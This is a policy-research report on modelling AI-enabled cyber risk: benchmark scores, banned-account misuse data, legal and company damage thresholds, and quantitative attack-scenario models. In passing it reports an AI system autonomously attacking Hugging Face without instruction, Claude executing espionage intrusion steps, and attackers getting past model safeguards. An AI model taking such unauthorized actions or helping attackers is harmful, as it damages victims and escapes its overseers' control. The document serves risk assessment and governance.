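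Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 new challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 12 of them but, by their count, none of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and 30% of those on developing malware, but only 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that other evaluations concentrated too much on exploits and neglected AI's ability to help attackers stay hidden. The evidence for this is mixed, because they also explain that the challenges on avoiding detection tended to need fewer consecutive steps. The model often made small errors in its commands, and longer tasks gave it more chances to make one. Its higher score on avoiding detection may therefore be due as much to the length of the tasks as to the stage of the attack.

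Those scores are now out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes a newer model that solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, though it completed none of the 13 challenges in a second, newer set from start to finish. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its models had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its own framework. Rodriguez and colleagues' conclusion that AI could not significantly assist high-impact attacks applied to a model that others have since surpassed.

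The argument about cost has lasted better than the scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind replaced the general types with more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage, worms and attacks on critical infrastructure. One or two experts per attack estimated the cost of each of the seven Kill Chain stages, and the company estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. Real attacks are a firmer basis than general types, although one or two experts are few for estimates this uncertain. A sample of past attacks also leaves out those that nobody carried out because they cost too much, and some of these will occur if AI makes a stage far cheaper.

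### What banned accounts reveal

DeepMind estimated what AI could do at each stage. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied where attackers actually use it, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, identified the techniques, and matched them to the 14-tactic version of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering every tactic.

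Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Risk models such as Murray and colleagues' multiply their factors, so one zero makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to notice incomplete threats. For example, Anthropic would want to know if an inexperienced user accidentally produced an exploit that could spread by itself, even without malicious intent. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 60 is more worrying than one that scores 30, but not twice as likely to cause harm.

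Most of the activity was preparation. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, and 84% used it for defense evasion. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact, which usually come later in an attack, together made up less than 9% of the observations.

The small share of later-stage activity does not prove that AI was bad at it. Attackers may have had other tools for that work or switched to another company's model, and Anthropic may have banned some attackers before they got that far.

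Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, emphasises a shift towards the later stages of an attack, inside the victim's network. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9% between the first and second half of the year, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. In the longer report, Guru and colleagues also found a 6.2% rise in automated data theft and a 12% fall in tool development. But they call the shift "subtle" and write that the predominance of early-stage, preparatory work remained stable over the year.

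A larger change was in the share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher, which rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they saw more people of low and moderate skill asking for help with live operations. If that continues, risk modellers will have to stop assuming that novices get stuck soon after breaking in.

The sample limits how far anyone can generalise because it contains only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. It leaves out people who ran a downloadable model on their own computers or who hid their purpose well. Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a sample selected this way cannot establish that. It is better suited to comparing the accounts with one another.

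### Older warning signs and the chaining of stages

Among the banned accounts, skill and the number of techniques used were poor indicators of risk, though security teams have traditionally used both to judge how dangerous attackers are. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the risk score, after removing skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For the number of techniques, it was 0.27. According to Anthropic, the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether someone used a chat window, a coding agent or a direct connection to the model made no measurable difference to the risk.

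The stage of the attack predicted an account's score better. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted a high score as well. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, because the score includes Claude's contribution and the possible impact, and both are likely to be larger when someone is already inside a victim's network.

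Even the stage at which attackers use AI may not remain a good sign of how dangerous they are for long, because more of them are starting to use it for the later stages. Guru and colleagues expect the most dangerous attackers to stand out by their scaffolding, the software around an AI model that lets it use tools and continue from one step to the next. Their main example is the Chinese espionage group, which received the maximum risk score of 100. Its use of 30 techniques across 13 tactics was not unusual, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. The group stood out because Claude carried out the steps itself and decided what to do next.

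This is one case, and the most extreme in the sample, so it illustrates the claim about scaffolding more than it tests it. Still, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) supports the claim from outside Anthropic's data. It warns of intrusions at machine speed by attackers who use AI agent frameworks originally meant for security testing.

Guru and colleagues found that all 13,873 of their observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but they conclude that no category covered an AI system that links the stages of an attack, changes direction in real time and acts without a person. CTID, MITRE's research centre for cyber defence, maintains a companion project called Attack Flow that records how the steps of an attack connect. But a diagram of connected steps need not show whether a person or an AI system chose them, which is the distinction Guru and colleagues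 want to record. Their criticism dates from June. In October, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK gained new techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

The gap matters for risk models as well as for record-keeping. In an attack by people, somebody has to read the results of one stage and decide how to begin the next, which takes skilled labour. A modeller who estimates the cost or chance of success of each stage separately can easily leave out this work, and so miss the saving when AI does it instead.

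## How much damage counts as severe

Damage is the last factor in a cyber risk model. To set a limit on capability, a developer or lawmaker also has to decide how much damage is too much. Published thresholds range from $1 billion to hundreds of billions of dollars, and definitions with the same threshold can count quite different harms.

### The published amounts

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, contains its definition of a catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

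- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

For cyberattacks, the condition about human oversight may matter more than the dollar amount. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, people chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so the campaign would probably not have qualified however much damage it did. OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face fits the condition better because nobody told the models to attack. But to qualify, it would still have had to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

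The law also excludes harm from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by showing that a competitor's AI model already gives the same answers, though it could make that argument under the baseline NIST recommends, which includes existing AI models.

California's $1 billion damage threshold helps determine which risks a large developer must cover in its published safety framework and which incidents it must report to the state, normally within 15 days. It does not limit what a company may release. State officials must review each year whether the law still covers the right models and developers, but the definitions they must review do not include catastrophic risk, so the harm amounts could stay the same for a long time.

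Amendments to New York's RAISE Act will align it with California's law from 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the compromise replaced much of the original text with California's approach but kept several of New York's own provisions.

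OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The dollar threshold is at least a hundred times California's. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety measures also address smaller harms.

The lower amount appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. Under the framework, the risks OpenAI must assess include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures resemble California's, but the framework also covers attacks in which a model helps malicious people.

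An AI model that might contribute to a $5 billion attack could therefore pose a systemic risk under one OpenAI document but fall short of severe harm under the other. The amounts of harm in the two documents differ a hundredfold, yet the documents describe their highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words. This suggests that OpenAI did not derive that level from the amount of harm.

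The higher figure may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still applied the framework when it assessed Astra in September.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, went from its own figures to California's and then to none. An August policy from xAI (2025) paid particular attention to user requests that risked more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A December policy from xAI (2025) used California's definition instead. The version that xAI (2026) brought into force on 30 June contains neither a number of deaths nor a dollar amount.

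Dropping the figures probably changed little in practice. xAI had used them to identify which requests needed the most caution, not to decide which models to hold back. The December policy's numerical conditions for releasing a model covered restricted biology and chemistry questions and the model's honesty, but not cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind does not specify how much harm counts as severe. In version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, a model reaches the cyber threshold when its help with high-impact attacks is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) used the same phrase about manipulation that September.

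Unlike the other definitions, this one refers to "expected" harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of $100 billion in damage therefore counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. A company that applied the definition literally would have to estimate both the size and the probability of the harm. But outsiders can't check whether a model has reached "severe scale" as long as the term has no number. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even if uncertain, so that people know when they are getting close to one.

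None of the published amounts comes with a numerical probability. California's law covers "foreseeable and material" risks, xAI's August policy covered "foreseeable and non-trivial" ones, and OpenAI looks for a "plausible" route to severe harm. A risk threshold needs a likelihood as well as a severity, so these definitions are incomplete. Two companies could both set the amount at $1 billion and still disagree about whether a model is too risky, because one worries about a 1% chance of that much damage and the other only about a 10% chance.

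### Rules without an amount

The EU's code of practice treats cyber offence as a systemic risk, which companies must assess and reduce. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report for GovAI, quotes the code's description of this risk as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". That description gives no number of victims or dollars. The code also requires risk tiers, but these describe what a model can do.

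Two company policies show how this works. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to satisfy the code. OpenAI compares each model with the tiers, allows a safety margin, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. Under xAI's June policy, which borrows the code's terminology, the company will go ahead with a model only if it judges that each risk and the overall risk meet its acceptance criteria.

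These policies describe how the companies decide, but not how much risk from cyberattacks they would accept. xAI refers to risk tiers without listing them. A reader can check whether a company followed its procedure, but can't tell whether another company would have made the same decision.

The US federal government has based its threshold on capability instead of harm. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or specify an amount of damage. Since the tests are classified,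 the public can't work out what harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

### One large attack or many small crimes

Suppose an AI model helps criminals steal $10,000 from each of 100,000 people. The victims lose $1 billion, as much as in one very large attack, but the thefts may involve hundreds of unconnected criminals and take a year. Whether this counts as severe depends on the definition:

| Definition | Amount | Would many small crimes count? |
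|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No, the harm must come from a single incident |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses | Not towards this amount, which refers to a single incident |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Unclear |
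| xAI's policy of August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion | Ordinary theft would not, because the figures covered only terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction |
| xAI's policy of June 2026 | None | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | "Severe scale" | Perhaps, if each attack is "high-impact" |
| EU code of practice | None in its description of cyber offence | Possibly, according to GovAI's report |

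An earlier draft of California's SB 53 counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording could have covered a long campaign of fraud. The final law kept only "a single incident", but it also lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50.

The law's definitions do not specify where one incident ends and the next begins. A worm that spreads to thousands of companies after one release would presumably be a single incident. Thousands of thefts by one AI agent, working through a list of victims without supervision, are harder to classify.

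OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unclear about whether cumulative harm can count as severe. Its definition of severe harm does not limit it to a single event, and the danger OpenAI associates with its "High" cyber threshold is a large increase in the volume of existing attacks, which is cumulative harm. But the company closely tracks a type of risk only if the harm would be felt immediately or would be impossible to remedy, and losses that build up over a year seem to fail that test.

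The EU's wording is also open to interpretation. According to GovAI's report, it could cover AI that multiplies smaller attacks, as well as single catastrophes. The term "large-scale" supports that reading, but "sophisticated" counts against it, at least for simple frauds that AI only makes cheaper.

One practical reason to count only single events is that investigators can study one incident, add up its costs and ask what an AI model contributed, which they can't do for every theft in a year. But a single-event rule leaves out much of the criminal use that Anthropic has documented so far. If all 17 known targets of the criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 had each paid $500,000, the ransoms would have totaled $8.5 million, and it would take more than a hundred such campaigns to reach $1 billion.

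### How much cybercrime there is already

To judge how much AI adds to cumulative harm, a modeller needs to know how much damage cybercrime already does. GovAI's report compares 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Some come from security vendors, which have a commercial reason to make the problem look large, and others rely on questionable methods.

The report builds its own estimate from three sources:

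- Individuals lose about $200 billion a year directly, based on an American academic survey of victims.
- Businesses lose about $200 billion a year, including the cost of responding to attacks, based on a British government survey.
- Additional spending on defence comes to about $100 billion a year, based on figures for the global cybersecurity market.

The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Surveys of victims avoid some of the bias in figures based on reported crimes. But the researchers had to scale British and American results up to the whole world, and people elsewhere may suffer different crimes or lose different shares of their income.

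If cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage in total, a 20% rise would add $100 billion. According to the report, that would reach the level at which some companies consider extra safeguards necessary. If OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the rise would have to be 40%. The uncertainty about the total matters even more, because adding $100 billion would take a doubling of cybercrime at the bottom of the confidence interval but only a 10% rise at the top.

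The amount of damage that counts as severe has to depend on whether the law counts single incidents or cumulative harm. By the same arithmetic, California's $1 billion limit is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so if the law counted cumulative harm, a model that made criminals very slightly more productive could exceed it. A limit high enough to suit a year of crime would allow many single disasters.

GovAI's report stresses that criminals could cause a 20% rise by using existing methods more efficiently, without any new kind of attack. Companies that test mainly for abilities no attacker has had before could miss this risk, because a model could lack all of those abilities and still help many ordinary criminals.

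Researchers could not be sure of detecting the $100 billion rise in cybercrime damage, even after it had happened, because the confidence interval for total damage is $900 billion wide. No single source records all the damage, many victims never report crimes, definitions of cybercrime change, and surveys measure losses in different ways.

Even a visible rise in the total would not show that AI was responsible. Cybercrime might have grown anyway, and AI also helps defenders, so it could reduce the damage overall. The total also includes defence spending. If companies doubled that spending for fear of AI, the total would rise by $100 billion even if crime stayed the same.

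GovAI's report also recommends looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ. These could show that criminals are adopting AI, but not how much money they make from it. A company that wants to limit cumulative harm will therefore have to rely on a forecast, because it can't wait for damage statistics to show that it has gone too far.

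### Harms that dollar amounts leave out

Several of the definitions count deaths separately, since a dollar figure would miss them. But counting deaths still leaves out much of the harm from an attack on a hospital. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. Delayed treatment can harm many patients without causing 50 deaths that anyone can trace to the attack.

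The harm from espionage is even harder to express in dollars, because a spy who copies a government's documents destroys nothing. California's definition of property includes intangible property, so it might cover stolen trade secrets, but a court would have to put a price on them. The $500 billion estimate in GovAI's report covers only certain costs of crime. It leaves out losses of intellectual property, damage to reputations and effects on national security because they are too hard to measure.

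Even the financial figures don't all measure the same thing. California counts damage to property and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage, while GovAI's total includes the cost of preventing attacks. If an attack closed a factory for a month, the lost sales would be economic damage but might not be damage to property.

Definitions without numbers can cover more kinds of harm. xAI's June policy refers to harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which would include the theft of a state secret or an attack like Stuxnet. But xAI does not say how much harm to any of these would be too much.

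Some geopolitical effects do not require an attack. Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their systems before criminals had similar tools. Chatham House reports concern that most governments and central banks could become dependent on American companies for their cyber defence. A risk model that counted only damage from attacks would treat this restriction purely as a benefit and leave out the harm to countries without access.

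## Nine attack scenarios with estimated damages

To compare an AI model with a damage threshold, a developer or regulator needs an estimate of how much damage the model would add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides such estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack. It fills in the four-factor formula from SaferAI's method paper for attackers without AI, then estimates how each factor would change as AI models score higher on hacking tests.

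In the method paper, Murray and colleagues say they hope to be able to conclude that if a model scores above a certain level on a test, the expected yearly damage will very probably exceed a stated amount, such as $1 billion. A regulator could compare that estimate with a risk threshold.

### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by its actor, target and type of attack. They classify actors using RAND's scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. They took targets from the American and British governments' lists of critical sectors and sorted these into four groups: organisations with a lot of money or data, organisations that interest spies, infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, and transport and emergency services. They began with Google DeepMind's list of attack types, but found that its entries were often single steps, such as phishing,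 which only gives an attacker a way in. They worked with cybersecurity experts to define fuller attacks, such as ransomware and the sabotage of industrial equipment.

Combining the three lists gives far too many scenarios to model. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and dropped any that were unrealistic (a hobbyist attacking a power grid), nearly identical to another, or unlikely to benefit much from AI. Nine remained:

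| | Level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Smaller businesses and regional banks | Phishing, then diverting an invoice payment |
| 2 | OC2 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion, using bought login details |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium businesses | Phishing for login details to sell to other criminals |
| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Denial of service, sometimes for ransom |
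| 5 | OC3 | Small and medium businesses | Ransomware |
| 6 | OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| 7 | OC4 | A regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| 8 | OC4 | A major electricity company | Sabotage |
| 9 | OC5 | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Espionage |

Scenarios 5 and 6 are paired, as are 7 and 8, to test whether AI lets the same attackers target bigger and better-defended victims.

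The researchers kept only attacks that they expected AI to help with, so their finding that AI helps with most of them is unsurprising and can't show how often AI helps attackers in general. Because they also preferred common attacks, none of the nine scenarios involves a destructive worm or a target in transport or the emergency services.

### One scenario in numbers

The fifth scenario is the one that Murray and colleagues document most fully. A gang of about ten people attacks businesses with 75 to 250 employees, locks their files, and threatens to publish stolen data unless they pay. These are the estimates for a world in which AI gives the gang no significant help:

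| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given only for single stages |
| Damage per success | About $0.8 million | Ransom $50,000 to $400,000, recovery $0.3 million to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives the yearly damage:

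10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

That is about 128 successful attacks a year. Each does far less damage than California's $1 billion threshold, so this scenario matters only if the damage is added up across attacks.

Public data on criminals is scarce, so the researchers had to rely heavily on assumptions to estimate the number of gangs. They began with about 700 "affiliates", the people and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger operators. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of the gangs attacked businesses of this size, that 40% of those both locked and stole data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. This gives roughly 10 gangs. The range is 1 to 40, which alone moves the estimated yearly damage from about $10 million to about $410 million.

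They estimated the number of attempts in three ways: 150 a year from a gang's workload, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from a guess at how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to workload. But the estimate of 350 assumes about 35 successful attacks per gang per year, while 200 attempts with a 6.4% chance of success produce only about 13. The baseline may therefore be too low, unless the records come from unusually successful criminals.

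Murray and colleagues also checked their figures against outside data. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these gangs, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are close, but ransoms make up only about a fifth of the damage in this scenario. The rest is the cost of recovery, which the researchers took from a survey by the security vendor Sophos. Sophos asked companies about their most significant attack, so its figures may overstate the cost of a typical one.

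### From benchmark scores to uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model to do the marking. They chose two:

- Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, on subjects such as cryptography and website security.
- BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. An AI model has to find, exploit or patch them.

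The researchers then ranked the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench they used the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has no such measure, so they had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings, and asked a human expert to check part of the result.

They could then ask experts to imagine that criminals have an AI model that can solve this task and every easier one, and to estimate how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack, how likely they would be to get through each stage, and how much damage they would do. Repeating the question for harder tasks links test performance to each factor. When a new AI model comes out, a user can look up its score without surveying the experts again.

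Looking up a score is complicated because AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In the best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues knew of, OpenAI's o3 model had found five of the flaws, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty, counting from the easiest. They added these positions to get 113. The positions from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

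Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. The researchers assumed it would have failed the tasks Anthropic didn't run, and credited it with solving roughly the easier half of the benchmark.

Murray and colleagues used these two scores in their latest simulations, in October 2025, although the BountyBench leaderboard did not yet include newer models. The study's "state of the art" therefore means the AI of 2025. AI models have since become far better at writing exploits, so the estimates at this level should not be taken as describing the present. The study's higher level is "saturation", at which an AI model can solve even the hardest task that the experts considered. The estimates stop there, so a model that can do much more would get the same result as one that only just reaches saturation.

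Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make the estimates, and nine accepted. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and answered again. The human experts worked only on the small-business ransomware scenario, because it alone required 50 estimates from each person.

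For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. The model also estimated the small-business scenario, so the researchers could compare its answers with the human ones. One human expert read all the simulated estimates to look for implausible ones.

The researchers combine the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Values near the expert's best guess come up more often than extreme ones. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a spread of possible yearly damages, from which the researchers calculate an average and a range. Because each draw uses a single expert, an expert who is pessimistic about several factors produces some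 very high damage estimates, which would be rarer if the computer mixed answers from different experts.

### Higher damage in seven of nine scenarios

With 2025 AI, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still at saturation. The largest increase at the 2025 level was in OC1 phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI already gave real help with writing personal messages and researching their recipients.

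In the small-business ransomware scenario, the simulated experts expected fairly modest changes. Their most likely estimate for the number of gangs rose from 10 to about 12 with 2025 AI and about 18 at saturation. Their estimate of the recovery cost rose from $650,000 to about $700,000 with 2025 AI and $760,000 at saturation.

The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of 2025 would get in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculate the average from an expert's range like this:

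average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 2, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 48, with an average of 15. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. The expected damage falls by a third even though the expert hasn't predicted that AI will hinder the attacker. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

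The results show no consistent advantage for either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers, but skill may still matter. Each skill level is paired with its own targets and types of attack, so a difference between the OC1 and OC5 scenarios could come from any of the three. To isolate the effect of skill, a modeller would have to model the same attack on the same target at several skill levels.

No single one of the four factors accounted for most of the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly added attackers, while in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that attacking more often would increase the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure, and AI does little to reduce either.

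The effect of target size differed between the paired scenarios. As AI improved, more ransomware gangs attacked small businesses, but the number attacking large companies hardly changed. Among electricity companies, large targets drew more additional attackers than small ones, especially at saturation, but successful attacks against them increased less.

### Disagreement about quantities

In the small-business scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were as much as 70% lower.

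Multiplying the estimates makes such gaps much wider. If each of three quantities is 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. The human experts expected a far larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the simulated results may all be too low, which matters because eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates.

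The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. They came from only nine experts, who disagreed about quantities, more so as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's average reported wide uncertainty, but others were as confident as those near it.

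Disagreements among the experts at the workshop explain part of the spread. Some doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because the hardest part of joining the ransomware business isn't technical. The LockBit operation, for example, asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims take a threat more seriously if they know the gang's name. Others expected newcomers to do without an established operator, particularly in countries where the law is weak. The experts also disagreed about how often gangs would attack. AI could save a gang much of the technical work, but the gang might not want the attention that many more attacks would bring.

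On ransoms, sceptics pointed out that gangs already set their demands according to what a company can afford, and that asking for more may put the victim out of business. Their opponents thought AI might find more damaging data to use as leverage. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that excels at code would be good at negotiation.

Most of these are disagreements about how criminals run their business. Evidence about how gangs recruit, how they choose their workload and how victims decide whether to pay would be more useful than better hacking benchmarks, which would not resolve these disagreements.

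### Assumptions behind the totals

SaferAI's models require every stage of an attack to succeed, so if a gang steals a company's data but fails to lock its files, the model records no damage, even though the company still has to deal with the theft. Some criminals now prefer to steal data without locking files. Murray and colleagues mention the Cl0p group, which once did both but increasingly only steals data. The model probably understates the harm from such thefts.

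Other assumptions push the estimates up. Every attacker in a scenario has full access to the AI model's abilities, makes full use of them and faces no effective safeguards. The results are therefore estimates of risk before safeguards, not residual risk. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left it out because determined attackers could still get past most safeguards in 2025. The assumption of full access suits a model that anyone can download, but not one like Mythos, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations.

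The estimates also assume that defenders don't change, because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be true for a year or two, but a forecast for AI at saturation has to cover a longer period.

A more basic problem is that the study uses only two benchmarks to represent every skill an attacker needs. In the small-business scenario, the researchers link success in extortion to Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang can encrypt files. They concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests deception, so the largest increase at the 2025 level, which was in phishing, is among the results they support least.

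The scenarios are also narrow. The $102 million baseline for small-business ransomware is about 0.02% of the $500 billion that GovAI's report estimates for all cybercrime. A company deciding whether to release a model would want to know the model's effect on total damage, which Murray and colleagues say would take many more risk models to estimate. Their method also works poorly for entirely new attacks. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is still zero, even after AI makes such attacks possible.

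Average yearly damage is the wrong measure for a threshold defined by a single disaster, because a scenario with a low average can still include a small chance of catastrophe. Experts find such extremes very hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling them separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and consider the results better suited to comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Even the comparisons need care, since a narrow range of estimates was enough to make AI appear to hinder spies. The numbers are most useful for pinpointing disagreements. An expert who rejects the $102 million estimate can say which of the four factors is wrong and by how much, which is difficult with a phrase like "significant uplift".

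In the method paper, Murray and colleagues add that quantitative forecasts can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't change, something in the model needs revision. But a tenfold rise in the small-business scenario would add only about $0.9 billion a year, too little to notice when estimates of the total cost of cybercrime are uncertain by hundreds of billions. Researchers would have to track that particular kind of ransomware to test the forecast.

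### Berkeley's Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a related proposal in January 2026. They consider companies' thresholds too vague and too rigid, and want to replace a yes-or-no test of capability with a continually updated estimate of the probability that risk has become intolerable. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has several possible states, each with a probability. For instance, an arrow from "quality of the message" to "success of the attack" means that the probability of success depends on the quality of the message.

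SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones. They calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds at a given benchmark score, and can't be used to answer most other questions, such as how likely one stage is to succeed if another has. Jackson and colleagues want networks that include defenders and draw on evidence from benchmarks, simulated attacks, reports of real incidents and expert opinion. They present random sampling as an alternative that usually requires historical data. SaferAI combined the two by sampling from a network whose values came largely from expert judgement.

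An important advantage of this approach is that new evidence can correct old opinions. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts an attack's success rate at 30%, and the modeller treats this as 10 cases with 3 successes. If researchers then observe 30 real attempts, of which 15 succeed, the combined estimate is (3 + 15) ÷ 40, or 45%. The expert's estimate counts for less as real cases accumulate.

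An analyst can also use a network to reason from effects to causes. If phishing losses suddenly rise, the analyst can enter that fact and see which causes have become more probable. Changing one variable at a time shows which improvement in AI would do most to push the risk past the threshold, and which defence would do most to prevent that.

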